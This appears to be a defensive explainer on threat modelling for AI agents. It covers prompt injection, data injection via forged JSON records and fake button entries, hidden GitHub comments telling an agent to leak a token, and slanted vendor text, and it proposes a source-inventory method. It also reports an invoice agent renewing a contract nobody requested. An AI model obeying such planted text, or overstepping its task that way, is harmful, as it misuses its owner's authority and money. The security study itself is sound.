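# Threat modelling for AI agents: poisoned data sources and the worst an agent can do

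## What an agent is and what a threat model describes

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it read data and call tools that act on other systems. Companies use agents to repair code, answer support tickets and process invoices. An agent acts on what it reads, and outsiders can add text to many of its sources, such as web pages, inboxes and shared files. An attacker may therefore be able to steer an agent by leaving text where the agent will find it, without breaking into any software.

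Threat modelling means setting out what in a system is worth protecting, who might attack it, what they can reach and what would stop them, preferably before the system goes live. Security engineers developed its methods for conventional programs, decades before language models were used as agents. Most of those methods also apply to agents, but using them requires a fairly exact understanding of how an agent works and whose authority it uses when it acts.

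### The agent loop

*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition Willison settled on after collecting 211 others on Twitter. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching mail, editing a record or sending a payment. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, gives the model text, reads its reply and carries out any tool calls it contains.

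*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools (each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes), some facts about the computer, and the user's request.
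2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the tool that runs commands, with a command that prints the README.
3. The harness runs the command and appends both the request and the printed file to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back. The model now produces its next choice with the contents of the file in front of it, perhaps a command that edits the file.
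5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call.

An agent's context is all the text the model receives at a given step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a tool result from the third step is still there at the thirtieth. A single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, and if the history approaches the model's context limit, the harness replaces it with a condensed version. This history is the agent's only memory within a task. For memory that lasts longer, Willison favours extra tools, which might save notes to a file and read them back another day.

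*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same loop and sorts what enters it by trust. The developer's instructions and the user's request are trusted. Tool results are untrusted, because whoever runs the agent does not fully control the systems that return them. Reference databases and training data fall in between. All of it influences the model, and everything the agent receives while running ends up in the same context. For a threat model, it is more practical to define untrusted content as anything the agent reads that an attacker could plausibly write or alter.

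### Credentials and authority

A mail server or a bank checks a credential before it carries out a request. A credential is a password, key or token that identifies whoever is asking, and agents use credentials as other programs do. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six agencies from five countries warn that attackers can steal an agent's keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to issue short-lived credentials that each work for only one task and one resource, and to keep them out of the model's context.

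That protects the key but does little to prevent misuse by the agent that legitimately holds it. If the model requests a payment, the harness attaches the credential and sends the request, regardless of what text prompted it, unless another check blocks it.

Authentication uses a credential to establish who is making a request. Authorization is the separate decision about whether that party may take a particular action, and it is more complicated for an agent because the agent usually works for someone else. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), distinguishes several arrangements. An agent may have a service account, which gives it its own identity, like any background program. It may have delegated authority, with a token that names both the user who gave permission and the agent using it. Or it may act as the user outright, which South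 calls impersonation and wants developers to abandon. If an impersonating agent makes a payment, the logs attribute it to the user, who may never have seen it, and an investigator cannot tell afterwards which of them made it.

Even without an attacker, a properly delegated credential can permit more than anyone intended. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor is on the permitted list and the amount is within the limit, but renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. An employee would recognise the new commitment and refer it to someone more senior, and conventional software would stop because the case falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal serves its task and go ahead.

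Security engineers limit such surprises with a long-standing rule called least privilege, which gives a program or person only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two everyday examples of breaking it: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The rule is harder to apply to agents because much of their usefulness comes from finding steps that no developer listed. In a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". According to South, granting broad permission in advance conflicts with the rule, while asking the user every time produces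 thousands of requests and a habit of approving them unread.

### Conventional threat modelling

Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* organises threat modelling around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the work was good enough. The team answers the first question by drawing a data flow diagram. The diagram shows the people and outside systems that interact with the application, the processes that handle data, the places that store it, and arrows for the data moving between them.

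The team then marks assets, attackers, entry points and trust boundaries on or beside the diagram. Assets are things of value that need protection. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists examples from credit card data to customer trust, and for AI systems Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds the integrity of prompts and of the agent's own actions. Attackers may be strangers, business partners, employees or thieves with a stolen password. Entry points are the places where data or requests come in from outside, such as a web form or a mailbox. A trust boundary is where the level of trust changes, such as between the public internet and a company's private network. A system that receives data across a trust boundary needs to check who sent it, whether the sender is allowed to send it, and whether the content is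 valid.

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a memo to Microsoft's product teams, distinguished three words that people often use interchangeably. A threat is something undesirable that could happen to the system, a vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack is what a malicious person does to exploit the flaw. The memo also introduced STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat, which is still the usual checklist. A team considers each kind of threat for every element in a diagram of the system.

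| Kind of threat | Meaning | Example in conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | An attacker forges a login token |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without authorization | An attacker alters the amount of a transaction in transit |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A customer disowns an order that the logs failed to record |
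| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not have it | A service returns more fields than the caller needs |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its users | An attacker floods a public service with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than was granted | An attacker uses a badly configured role to become an administrator |

A useful entry in a threat model is specific. Microsoft says it should name the attacker, the conditions the attack depends on, what the attacker does and what happens to the assets. "Payment fraud" is too vague. A better entry is "a former employee whose password still works changes a supplier's account number so that the next payment goes to himself", because a reader can see which condition to remove.

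STRIDE was written for programs that follow known paths through their code, and it has limits even for those. Microsoft recommends it for beginners who might otherwise overlook a whole category of threat, but warns that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will reveal. It is still useful for agents. Kohnfelder and Garg listed "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly" as a form of tampering, which fairly describes an agent that edits a record because it followed instructions in a stranger's email. OpenAI also recommends STRIDE for agent deployments, but says the team should treat the agent as an actor inside the company as well as a piece of software in the diagram.

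### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is an attack in which text in the model's context changes its behaviour against the user's intent. An attacker may type that text into the system directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it in a message, document or web page that the agent later reads.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C illustrates indirect prompt injection with a job applicant. The applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter gives the CV to the model.

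Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. The program has some authority of its own, and another party tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. To let the compiler save statistics about its own use, Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

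Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The compiler was supposed to write output to whatever file the user chose. It could not sensibly refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing the billing file by name would have meant adding a new check for every sensitive file later put beside it. The code had been correct until Tymshare granted the extra permission, and someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice the problem.

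Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some of its applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred what he called capabilities. Instead of a file name, the user gives the compiler a reference that identifies the file and carries permission to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no such reference to give.

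An agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has its owner's permission to spend money or change records, and it reads text from people who lack that permission. David C considers the agent's case harder and calls the language model "inherently confusable". Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but a model has no built-in division between instructions it should follow and text it should only read. He therefore advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack rather than count on preventing it.

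The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in a purchasing department. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then has the agent alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action they record.

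### The example company

The method is easier to follow with an example. A fictional company with a similar arrangement uses two agents to do part of the work of paying its suppliers.

| | Invoice agent | Supplier-records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | A mailbox open to outsiders, the supplier database, a contracts folder, and its own notes from earlier tasks | The invoice agent's notes |
| Can do | Send email, propose changes to suppliers' bank details, and submit payments of up to €10,000 each | Approve changes to suppliers' bank details |

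The payments come from an account that holds €3 million, and they have no daily cap. The agents keep working when staff are away, from 18:00 to 08:00 and at weekends.

In an ordinary run, a supplier emails an invoice. The invoice agent's harness places the company's instructions in the context, and the model requests the email and receives its text as a tool result. The model then requests the supplier's database entry, which includes the bank account, and the supplier's contract so it can compare the price. If everything matches, the model requests a payment, the harness submits it with the company's credential, and the agent saves a note of what it did.

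When a supplier writes to say it has changed banks, the invoice agent proposes the new account number and records the reason in its notes. The supplier-records agent reads the notes and approves the change, and the supplier's next payment goes to the new account.

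## How attacking an agent's data differs from attacking its software

Suppose someone wants to steal from the company that pays its suppliers through the invoice agent. A conventional attacker might look for a flaw in the mail server or the payment software, or steal an employee's password. An attacker who works through the agent's data can instead email the mailbox the agent reads. The mail server handles that email correctly and the agent's credential is genuine, so any harm comes from what the model does after receiving the text.

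| | Attack on software | Attack on an agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | A route to a flawed program, a stolen credential, or a chance to alter the code | The ability to write somewhere the agent reads |
| Flaw to patch | Usually a specific fault that a developer can correct | Often none, since every program involved works as its developers intended |
| Success | Usually repeatable against the same version | Varies with the model, the wording and the attempt |
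| When the harm occurs | When the attacker exploits the flaw or the altered code runs | When the agent acts on the text, which may be long after the attacker wrote it |
| What the logs show | Often a strange login, a crash or an unknown program | Ordinary actions under the agent's own valid credentials |

### The comparison in detail

*Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference in access by comparing supply chains. The developers of a conventional program choose its libraries before release, from vendors they can identify, and can check each library's signature. An agent collects documents and tool results while it runs, and nobody can list them all beforehand. Anyone who writes one of those documents becomes a kind of supplier, without needing access to the agent's code, servers or model.

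How easily an attacker can poison an agent's data depends on the source. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, studied GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Only a project's maintainers write its README, which visitors' agents read. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, and the maintainers' agents read those, often with permission to change the project. An outsider can therefore reach the maintainers' agents much more easily than the visitors' agents. Some attackers start with better access. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a malicious employee whose emails the system trusts because they come from inside the organisation.

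A developer who finds a flaw in conventional software can normally correct it and block attacks that rely on it, but with prompt injection there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." Developers can fix weaknesses in individual products, but the model remains open to other injected text.

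Success is also less predictable. A database that accepts a malicious command once will normally accept it again, whereas a model's output varies. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of the tests. Even a low success rate is a serious risk when attempts are easy to repeat. If each email had an 8% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 20 would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that resists one email will probably resist a near copy. Repeated attempts also leave traces. David C expects attackers will have to refine their text, and advises companies to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack.

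The harm may come some time after the agent reads the text. Chang and colleagues describe an invoice with a planted instruction that applies only if the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. A tester who asked only for summaries would find nothing wrong, but a later request for payment would trigger the attack. If the agent saves planted text to its long-term memory, the delay can be longer still. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as the first of seven stages and the attacker's objective as the last.

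An investigator who checks the logs afterwards may see nothing unusual. If the invoice agent made a fraudulent payment, the logs would show its usual credential and an amount within its €10,000 limit. The agent's explanation might not help either, since Jiang and colleagues warn that an agent can misuse its privileges "while maintaining apparently coherent reasoning traces." David C therefore suggests recording the model's full input and output along with its tool calls.

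That record has to contain the text as the model received it, which may differ from what a person sees. Nakibly and Babo found an issue from July 2026 in the project for Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent. It looked like an ordinary bug report on the website, but the underlying text included a comment that GitHub never displays, so a maintainer who went back to the page would not have seen the attack. The comment was addressed to the project's own agent. It described an invented maintenance procedure and gave instructions to copy an access token to a place where a later step could expose it.

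### Instruction injection

The comment in the Gemini CLI issue is an instruction injection, in which the attacker plants a command for the model to obey. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual concern was a user typing hostile text into a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker is someone other than the user.

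They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion tools and test applications of their own. In the Edge browser, Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open. Text on that page could change the chatbot's behaviour even when it was invisible to the user. Greshake and colleagues also set out several ways of delivering the text:

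- An attacker can publish it on a web page and use search-engine tricks to make the page rank highly.
- An attacker can email it to someone whose assistant processes their mail.
- An attacker can slip it into a passage that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chatbot.
- A short piece of planted text can send the model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else.

"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) observes that planting instructions in text a model retrieves takes less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker may not need to script the steps, because a model given only a goal could sometimes work out how to pursue it, for example by running further searches to support a false claim. The paper compares processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, because either can determine what the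 system does next.

It is difficult to protect an agent by having it ignore every instruction that does not come from its user, because the user may want some of those instructions followed. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to an address. An agent asked to summarise the document should mention the request without acting on it, but an agent asked to carry out the document's steps should send the report. The invoice agent faces this problem every day, since an invoice is a stranger's request for money and the agent's job is to act on the valid ones.

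According to Wang and colleagues, many published defences look effective because the tests leave out tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. Without such tasks, a defence can score well by keeping outside text from influencing the agent at all, which would make an invoice agent useless. They built tests that include these tasks and tried eight defences. None combined strong protection, good performance on ordinary tasks and fast responses.

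### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not transfer

Security engineers have seen a similar confusion of commands and data in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In a SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into an ordinary field, such as a website's search box. A carelessly written program pastes that text into its own query, and the database runs the commands. The attacker may be able to read or alter the entire database.

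David C's post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published in December 2025, warns against treating prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection. SQL injection has a proper remedy, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with gaps and supplies the user's text separately, as values for those gaps. The database never interprets the values as commands, whatever they contain. This works because the database handles commands and data differently.

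A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts which is likely to come next. A developer can label an email as data, but the labels are more tokens in the same sequence. David C describes the current defences (detecting attacks, marking untrusted text, and training models to prioritise their real instructions) as attempts to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it. Blocking known phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

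David C concludes from this that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also thinks it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". However, the argument is about whether a defence can be guaranteed, and it is little help in estimating how often attacks succeed, because a model with no internal boundary between instructions and data can still learn to refuse most planted commands.

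David C's larger worry is that companies are adding language models to their software in much the same way that developers once added SQL to many websites, without protecting them from SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become widespread, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

### Data injection

Training a model to refuse planted commands does not help when the attacker's text contains no command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make a model mistake an outsider's text for facts from a trusted system.

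Choi and colleagues' method depends on the format in which tools return data. JSON, a common format, uses braces to mark where a record begins and ends, and quotation marks and colons to separate each field's name from its value. An email tool might give the model a single record with four fields: an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body. The researchers count the identifier and sender as trusted because the mail service fills them in, and the subject and body as untrusted because whoever wrote the email chose them.

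They express the difference from instruction injection in two formulas. Let I stand for the agent's instructions, T for trusted data, U for untrusted data and A for the text the attacker adds. In slightly simplified notation:

- Instruction injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)
- Data injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

The left-hand sides are the same because the attacker can write only to the untrusted fields. The sign ≈ means the model produces almost the same output in both situations. When instruction injection succeeds, the model responds as if A were part of its instructions and abandons the user's task for the attacker's. When data injection succeeds, the model responds as if a trusted tool had supplied A, and it continues the user's task using false information.

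Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a forged sender. The attacker writes an email whose body imitates the punctuation and field names that would end one record and begin another. The mail service delivers one message, from the attacker's address, but the model may respond as though it had received two, the second from a colleague. In the invoice agent's mailbox, the second message could appear to come from a supplier's usual address and announce a new bank account. Proposing such changes is part of the agent's job, so the message would not ask it to break any rule.

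Conventional software has a standard protection against this trick. Before placing text in a JSON field, a program puts a backslash in front of each quotation mark to show that it is part of the text. A parser, the part of a program that reads structured data, follows exact rules, so it never treats a mark with a backslash as the end of a field. A model interprets the format from patterns it has learned, so text that roughly resembles a boundary can have the same effect as a real one. Forged records with the backslashes succeeded 41.8% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When Choi and colleagues instead used curly quotation marks, dollar signs or parentheses, which a parser would reject as structure, the success rate stayed between 35.8% and 43.3%.

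#### Results on models alone

The main test of models alone used 157 cases based on calendars, shared files, emails, code discussions, paper reviews and web pages. In each case, the model had to answer a simple question about the data, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's answer. Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all current around the end of 2025.

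| | JSON data | Web page data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with no attack | 81.2–84.8% | 97.8–100% |
| Successful attacks | 31.3–43.3% | 33.3–100% |

The web page figures come from a weaker test of whether inexact punctuation misleads a model, because the attacker could copy the real format exactly. Web agents commonly receive a page as a simplified list of its buttons and text, and the agents in the study did not escape the punctuation in that list.

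Adding a random suffix that attackers could not predict to each JSON field name reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less. Stripping suspicious punctuation from untrusted fields worked about as well, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths, and the share of correct answers on JSON fell to between 67.9% and 72.3%.

#### Results on agents

Choi and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2 as an agent in simulated workplaces, where it handled email, banking, files and travel bookings. They wrote 108 data injections and compared them with 935 existing instruction injections. The data injections succeeded far more often. The instruction injections succeeded between 0% and 0.7% of the time, depending on the defence, and 0.2% of the time with no added defence.

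| Defence added to the agent | Successful data injections |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Classifier that screens incoming text | 50.0% |
| Second model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan made before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% |
| Separate models for reading untrusted text and choosing tools | 25.0% |
| Separate models, plus rules on where data may go | 23.1% |
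| Rules on which tool calls the agent may make | 22.2% |
| Separate models, plus strict tracking of all data | 0% |

The classifier detected 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections, which didn't contain any of the phrases it had learned to look for. The second model raised an alarm in 14 cases but identified the real cause in only one, because it was checking whether the agent had abandoned the user's task, and the agent was still doing that task. Strict tracking stopped every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

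The comparison somewhat favours defences against instruction injection, because those injections came from a public benchmark that model developers may have trained against, while the data injections were new. The agent tests also covered only one model. Even so, a low success rate for instruction injection is little evidence that an agent will reject a forged record.

Choi and colleagues also made data injection work on real products. Claude in Chrome and two other web agents number the buttons on a page so that the model can specify which one to click. A planted product review imitated the entry for a "Read More" button but gave it the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising reviews clicked "Buy Now" and made a purchase. Three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran a harmful command because a comment seemed to come from a project's maintainer. They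 also accepted a malicious code change when its description included a record of a review that had never taken place.

Asking the user for approval did not reliably help. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click a button without saying which one. The programming agents explained their actions, but their explanations were based on the forged information, so a user would probably have found them convincing.

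Software patches can prevent some of these attacks. The button attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives buttons random labels. But random labels do not help when an attacker adds a fake entry to a list the agent reads as a whole, such as a false transaction in an account history it is adding up.

### Slanted content

An attacker can also influence an agent's decision without planting a command or forging a source. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this judgment manipulation. In its example, a reviewing agent scores a research paper too highly because the paper describes itself as widely admired by leading experts. A product review might similarly persuade a shopping agent to make a poor purchase.

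Their definition compares two decisions. Let q be the user's request, d the material the agent has to judge, and δ some added text that would not change the answer of a correct reasoner. If J is the agent's decision, then it should satisfy

J(q, d + δ) = J(q, d).

Adding praise to a paper does not improve its research, so it should not change the paper's score. The definition works best when there is a correct answer to compare against. It is harder to apply to a choice between two reasonable products, or to a sales argument that is both self-interested and true.

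Defences that control tool calls do not address this problem. A reviewing agent is allowed to submit scores, including ones that are too high. The invoice agent could have the same problem if a supplier billed more than the contract price and attached a fluent explanation justifying the increase. Paying the invoice would require no forbidden action, but the agent would have misjudged whether the price matched the contract, which is the one judgment the company had asked it to make.

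Qu and colleagues base their argument on the design of existing defences and do not measure how often slanted text works. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected in their survey, seven aim to change a score or a ranking, which gives some idea of researchers' interest in this general goal. Most of those seven disguise or conceal their text, however, so they offer little evidence about openly persuasive writing.

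### Planted instructions on the live web

Researchers began publishing large counts of planted instructions in 2026. Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages at a time. It looked for typical phrases, used a model to judge each passage's purpose, and had people check the results. The search found pranks, attempts to improve a site's standing in AI answers, and instructions for AI systems to stay away. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly crude ones that looked like experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase may be from a very small base.

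*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed planted instructions among 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot. They appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites, while only 220 (1.8%) came from users commenting on someone else's site.

After adding examples from two other search services, they had 15,387 instructions to classify. Some served more than one purpose.

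| Apparent purpose | Number |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Overriding the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Influencing reputations, reviews or rankings | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Most of these instructions come from website owners who object to automated visitors. The instructions were fairly ineffective. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its original structure.

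Conditions on GitHub are closer to those at a company whose agents read messages from strangers. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments, mostly from June to September 2026, for text that the site does not display. They found 2,281 passages aimed at AI agents, about 16 per million items. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and most of the rest either restricted what agents could do or told them how to write. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one in every 3.3 million items.

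Those 43 attacks were more deliberate than most of what turned up on the open web. More than half targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run automated checks. One in five named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had studied the project's setup. Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After they removed the hidden comments, none of the attacks worked.

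The harmless notes may also become a problem, because any commenter can imitate them. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check. An agent that relied on such a note would be open to a simple form of data injection.

These counts probably understate the total. Google and Khodayari's team searched for familiar phrases, so they would have missed unusual wording, and Nakibly and Babo looked only at hidden text. None of these methods is suited to finding forged records or slanted reviews written in plain view, and none of these researchers examined private inboxes or shared company folders. Even an accurate average rate across the web would be a poor guide for the invoice agent, because a thief who targets the company only needs to send it an email.

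### Phishing and the confused deputy

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new. Criminals have long sent deceptive emails to people who can make payments, and Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988. OpenAI encourages the comparison with phishing. Its *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, the security term for manipulating people into giving something away.

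The resemblance has grown as models have improved. According to OpenAI, an early attack could be as simple as adding a direct command to a Wikipedia article. The 2025 email that worked half the time read like a message from a colleague about a company restructuring. Among several plausible tasks, it claimed that the recipient's AI assistant was authorized to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. OpenAI considers such an email as hard to spot as a lie, and the context needed to spot it is often missing.

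Some of the established advice therefore still applies. Companies already assume that customers will sometimes deceive the staff who handle refunds, and they limit how much each employee can give away. OpenAI recommends treating agents the same way. Hardy's analysis also applies, because the agent has authority that the email's author lacks.

An agent differs from an employee in several ways. It may receive text that no person can see, whereas an employee and a manager who open the same email see the same message. An ordinary mail program also keeps the sender's address apart from the message, so a clerk would see one email from one sender, with some odd punctuation in the body. A model has no equivalent separation.

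People are also more likely to stop when something seems wrong. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse, or at least ask the manager. The essay calls this an interruption reflex and argues that language models lack it. It also says models fall for tricks that would not fool a child. That now seems too strong for simple commands, which GPT-5.2 rarely obeyed in the tests by Choi and colleagues. The point about pausing holds up better. In the "Buy Now" attack, the agent had no reason to hesitate, because the information it had received indicated that it was opening more reviews.

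Hardy's remedy also only partly applies to agents. It lets a program act only on files for which its user has supplied a reference. The numbered buttons on a web page work a little like such references, and in the "Buy Now" attack the software matched the number to the correct button. The attack succeeded because the agent could use every button on the page and the planted review influenced which one it chose. Hardy's remedy would have prevented the purchase only if someone had decided beforehand that summarising reviews did not require the "Buy Now" button.

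The usual protection against invoice fraud has the same problem. A company can tell its clerks to confirm any change of bank details by phoning the supplier on a number already in its files. It can give the invoice agent the same rule, but the agent reads that rule in the same context as the attacker's email. If the email includes a convincing record of a call that never took place, the agent may conclude that it has already complied.

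## List what the agent reads and who can write to it

Threat modelling an agent starts with a list of every source of text that reaches its context and who can change each one, because an attacker who works through the agent's data needs a source they can write to. In its advice on AI systems, Microsoft puts mapping the entry points of untrusted data first. It also warns teams to study the system as it operates, because design documents tend to simplify it.

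A team can start by taking the complete model input from several ordinary tasks and marking each passage with the tool, file or person that supplied it. The team then adds sources that the agent reads only occasionally, such as attachments, help pages and error messages. For each source, it records five things.

| What to record | Question to answer |
|---|---|
| Writers | Who can put text here, either directly or because someone copies it? |
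| Authentication | Does anything check the writer's identity, and whose identity is it? |
| Lifetime | How long would planted text stay where the agent can find it? |
| Other readers | Which other tasks, users or agents read the same source? |
| Decisions | What does the agent decide on the strength of this source? |

*Trident* (2026), a proposed design for securing agents, has a strict rule that suits the first column. Every source is untrusted unless someone declares it trusted, which is allowed only if no attacker can write to it. Free text in tool results, email bodies, web pages and file contents all count as written by the attacker. No source can become trusted while the agent is running. The user's own calendar might qualify as trusted, but not if it displays invitations from strangers. Trident assumes these declarations are correct, so its protection depends on someone having checked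 them.

*MemLineage* (2026) describes an agent whose memory entries are digitally signed by the user, the agent itself, or another agent or tool with permission to write there. A signature shows which of them wrote an entry, but an entry the agent wrote after reading a stranger's email can have a genuine signature and still be false.

The last column is needed because, as Qu and colleagues warn, slanted content can sway a decision without containing any command. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a vendor could influence users' choices by controlling only the text about its own product. The vendor knew nothing about the user, but the agent did. The planted text told the agent to keep the product in view, connect it to whatever it knew of the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models, including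 GPT-5, took turns playing the users. Across three test environments, the share of users who chose the vendor's product rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points. Real customers may be harder to persuade than simulated ones. Still, a team that recorded only who could change the product page would have missed its influence on the purchase.

An agent may still need to read an untrusted source. The invoice agent, for example, cannot do its job without reading email from strangers. The team can use the source's entry in the list to see which decisions should not depend on that source alone.

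### Why "internal" does not mean trusted

Outsiders can write text that ends up in support tickets, server logs and customer databases, which many companies would call internal because outsiders cannot log in to them. Customers write the body of a support ticket. A web server's log usually includes the web address each visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request, and the visitor controls both. A customer database contains names, delivery notes and complaints that people typed into a form.

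Copying also removes evidence of where text came from. An email shows its sender, but a ticket made from that email may show only the employee who opened the ticket, and a weekly summary of tickets may show no names. An agent that reads the summary receives a stranger's unchecked words from a company system. Microsoft warns that trust assumptions "quietly accumulate" in this way as software retrieves, transforms, stores and reuses context.

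The writers column has to name whoever composed the text, so a source sometimes has to be split. A row in an orders database might contain an order number from the company's own software and a delivery note from the customer, which need separate entries. The split is only useful if the agent's software keeps those fields apart, since a customer could otherwise use the delivery note for data injection.

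### Sources that teams overlook

Some text enters an agent's context without anyone asking for it. Google's security guidance, the Secure AI Framework, distinguishes a user's instructions from data that an application collects in the background, such as sensor readings, application state and recently opened documents. If an employee opens a stranger's PDF in the morning, its text might still be in the assistant's context when they ask an unrelated question in the afternoon.

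Other sources are easy to miss because they look like parts of the agent. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes attacks through three such sources in its ten main risks for agents: poisoned memory, poisoned components that the agent loads while running, and forged messages between agents.

### Memory

An agent's long-term memory usually starts empty, and the agent fills it from what it reads at work. Planted text that gets into memory can affect tasks even after the original page or email is gone. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says in O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, but a false fact in memory "may be recalled and acted on weeks later".

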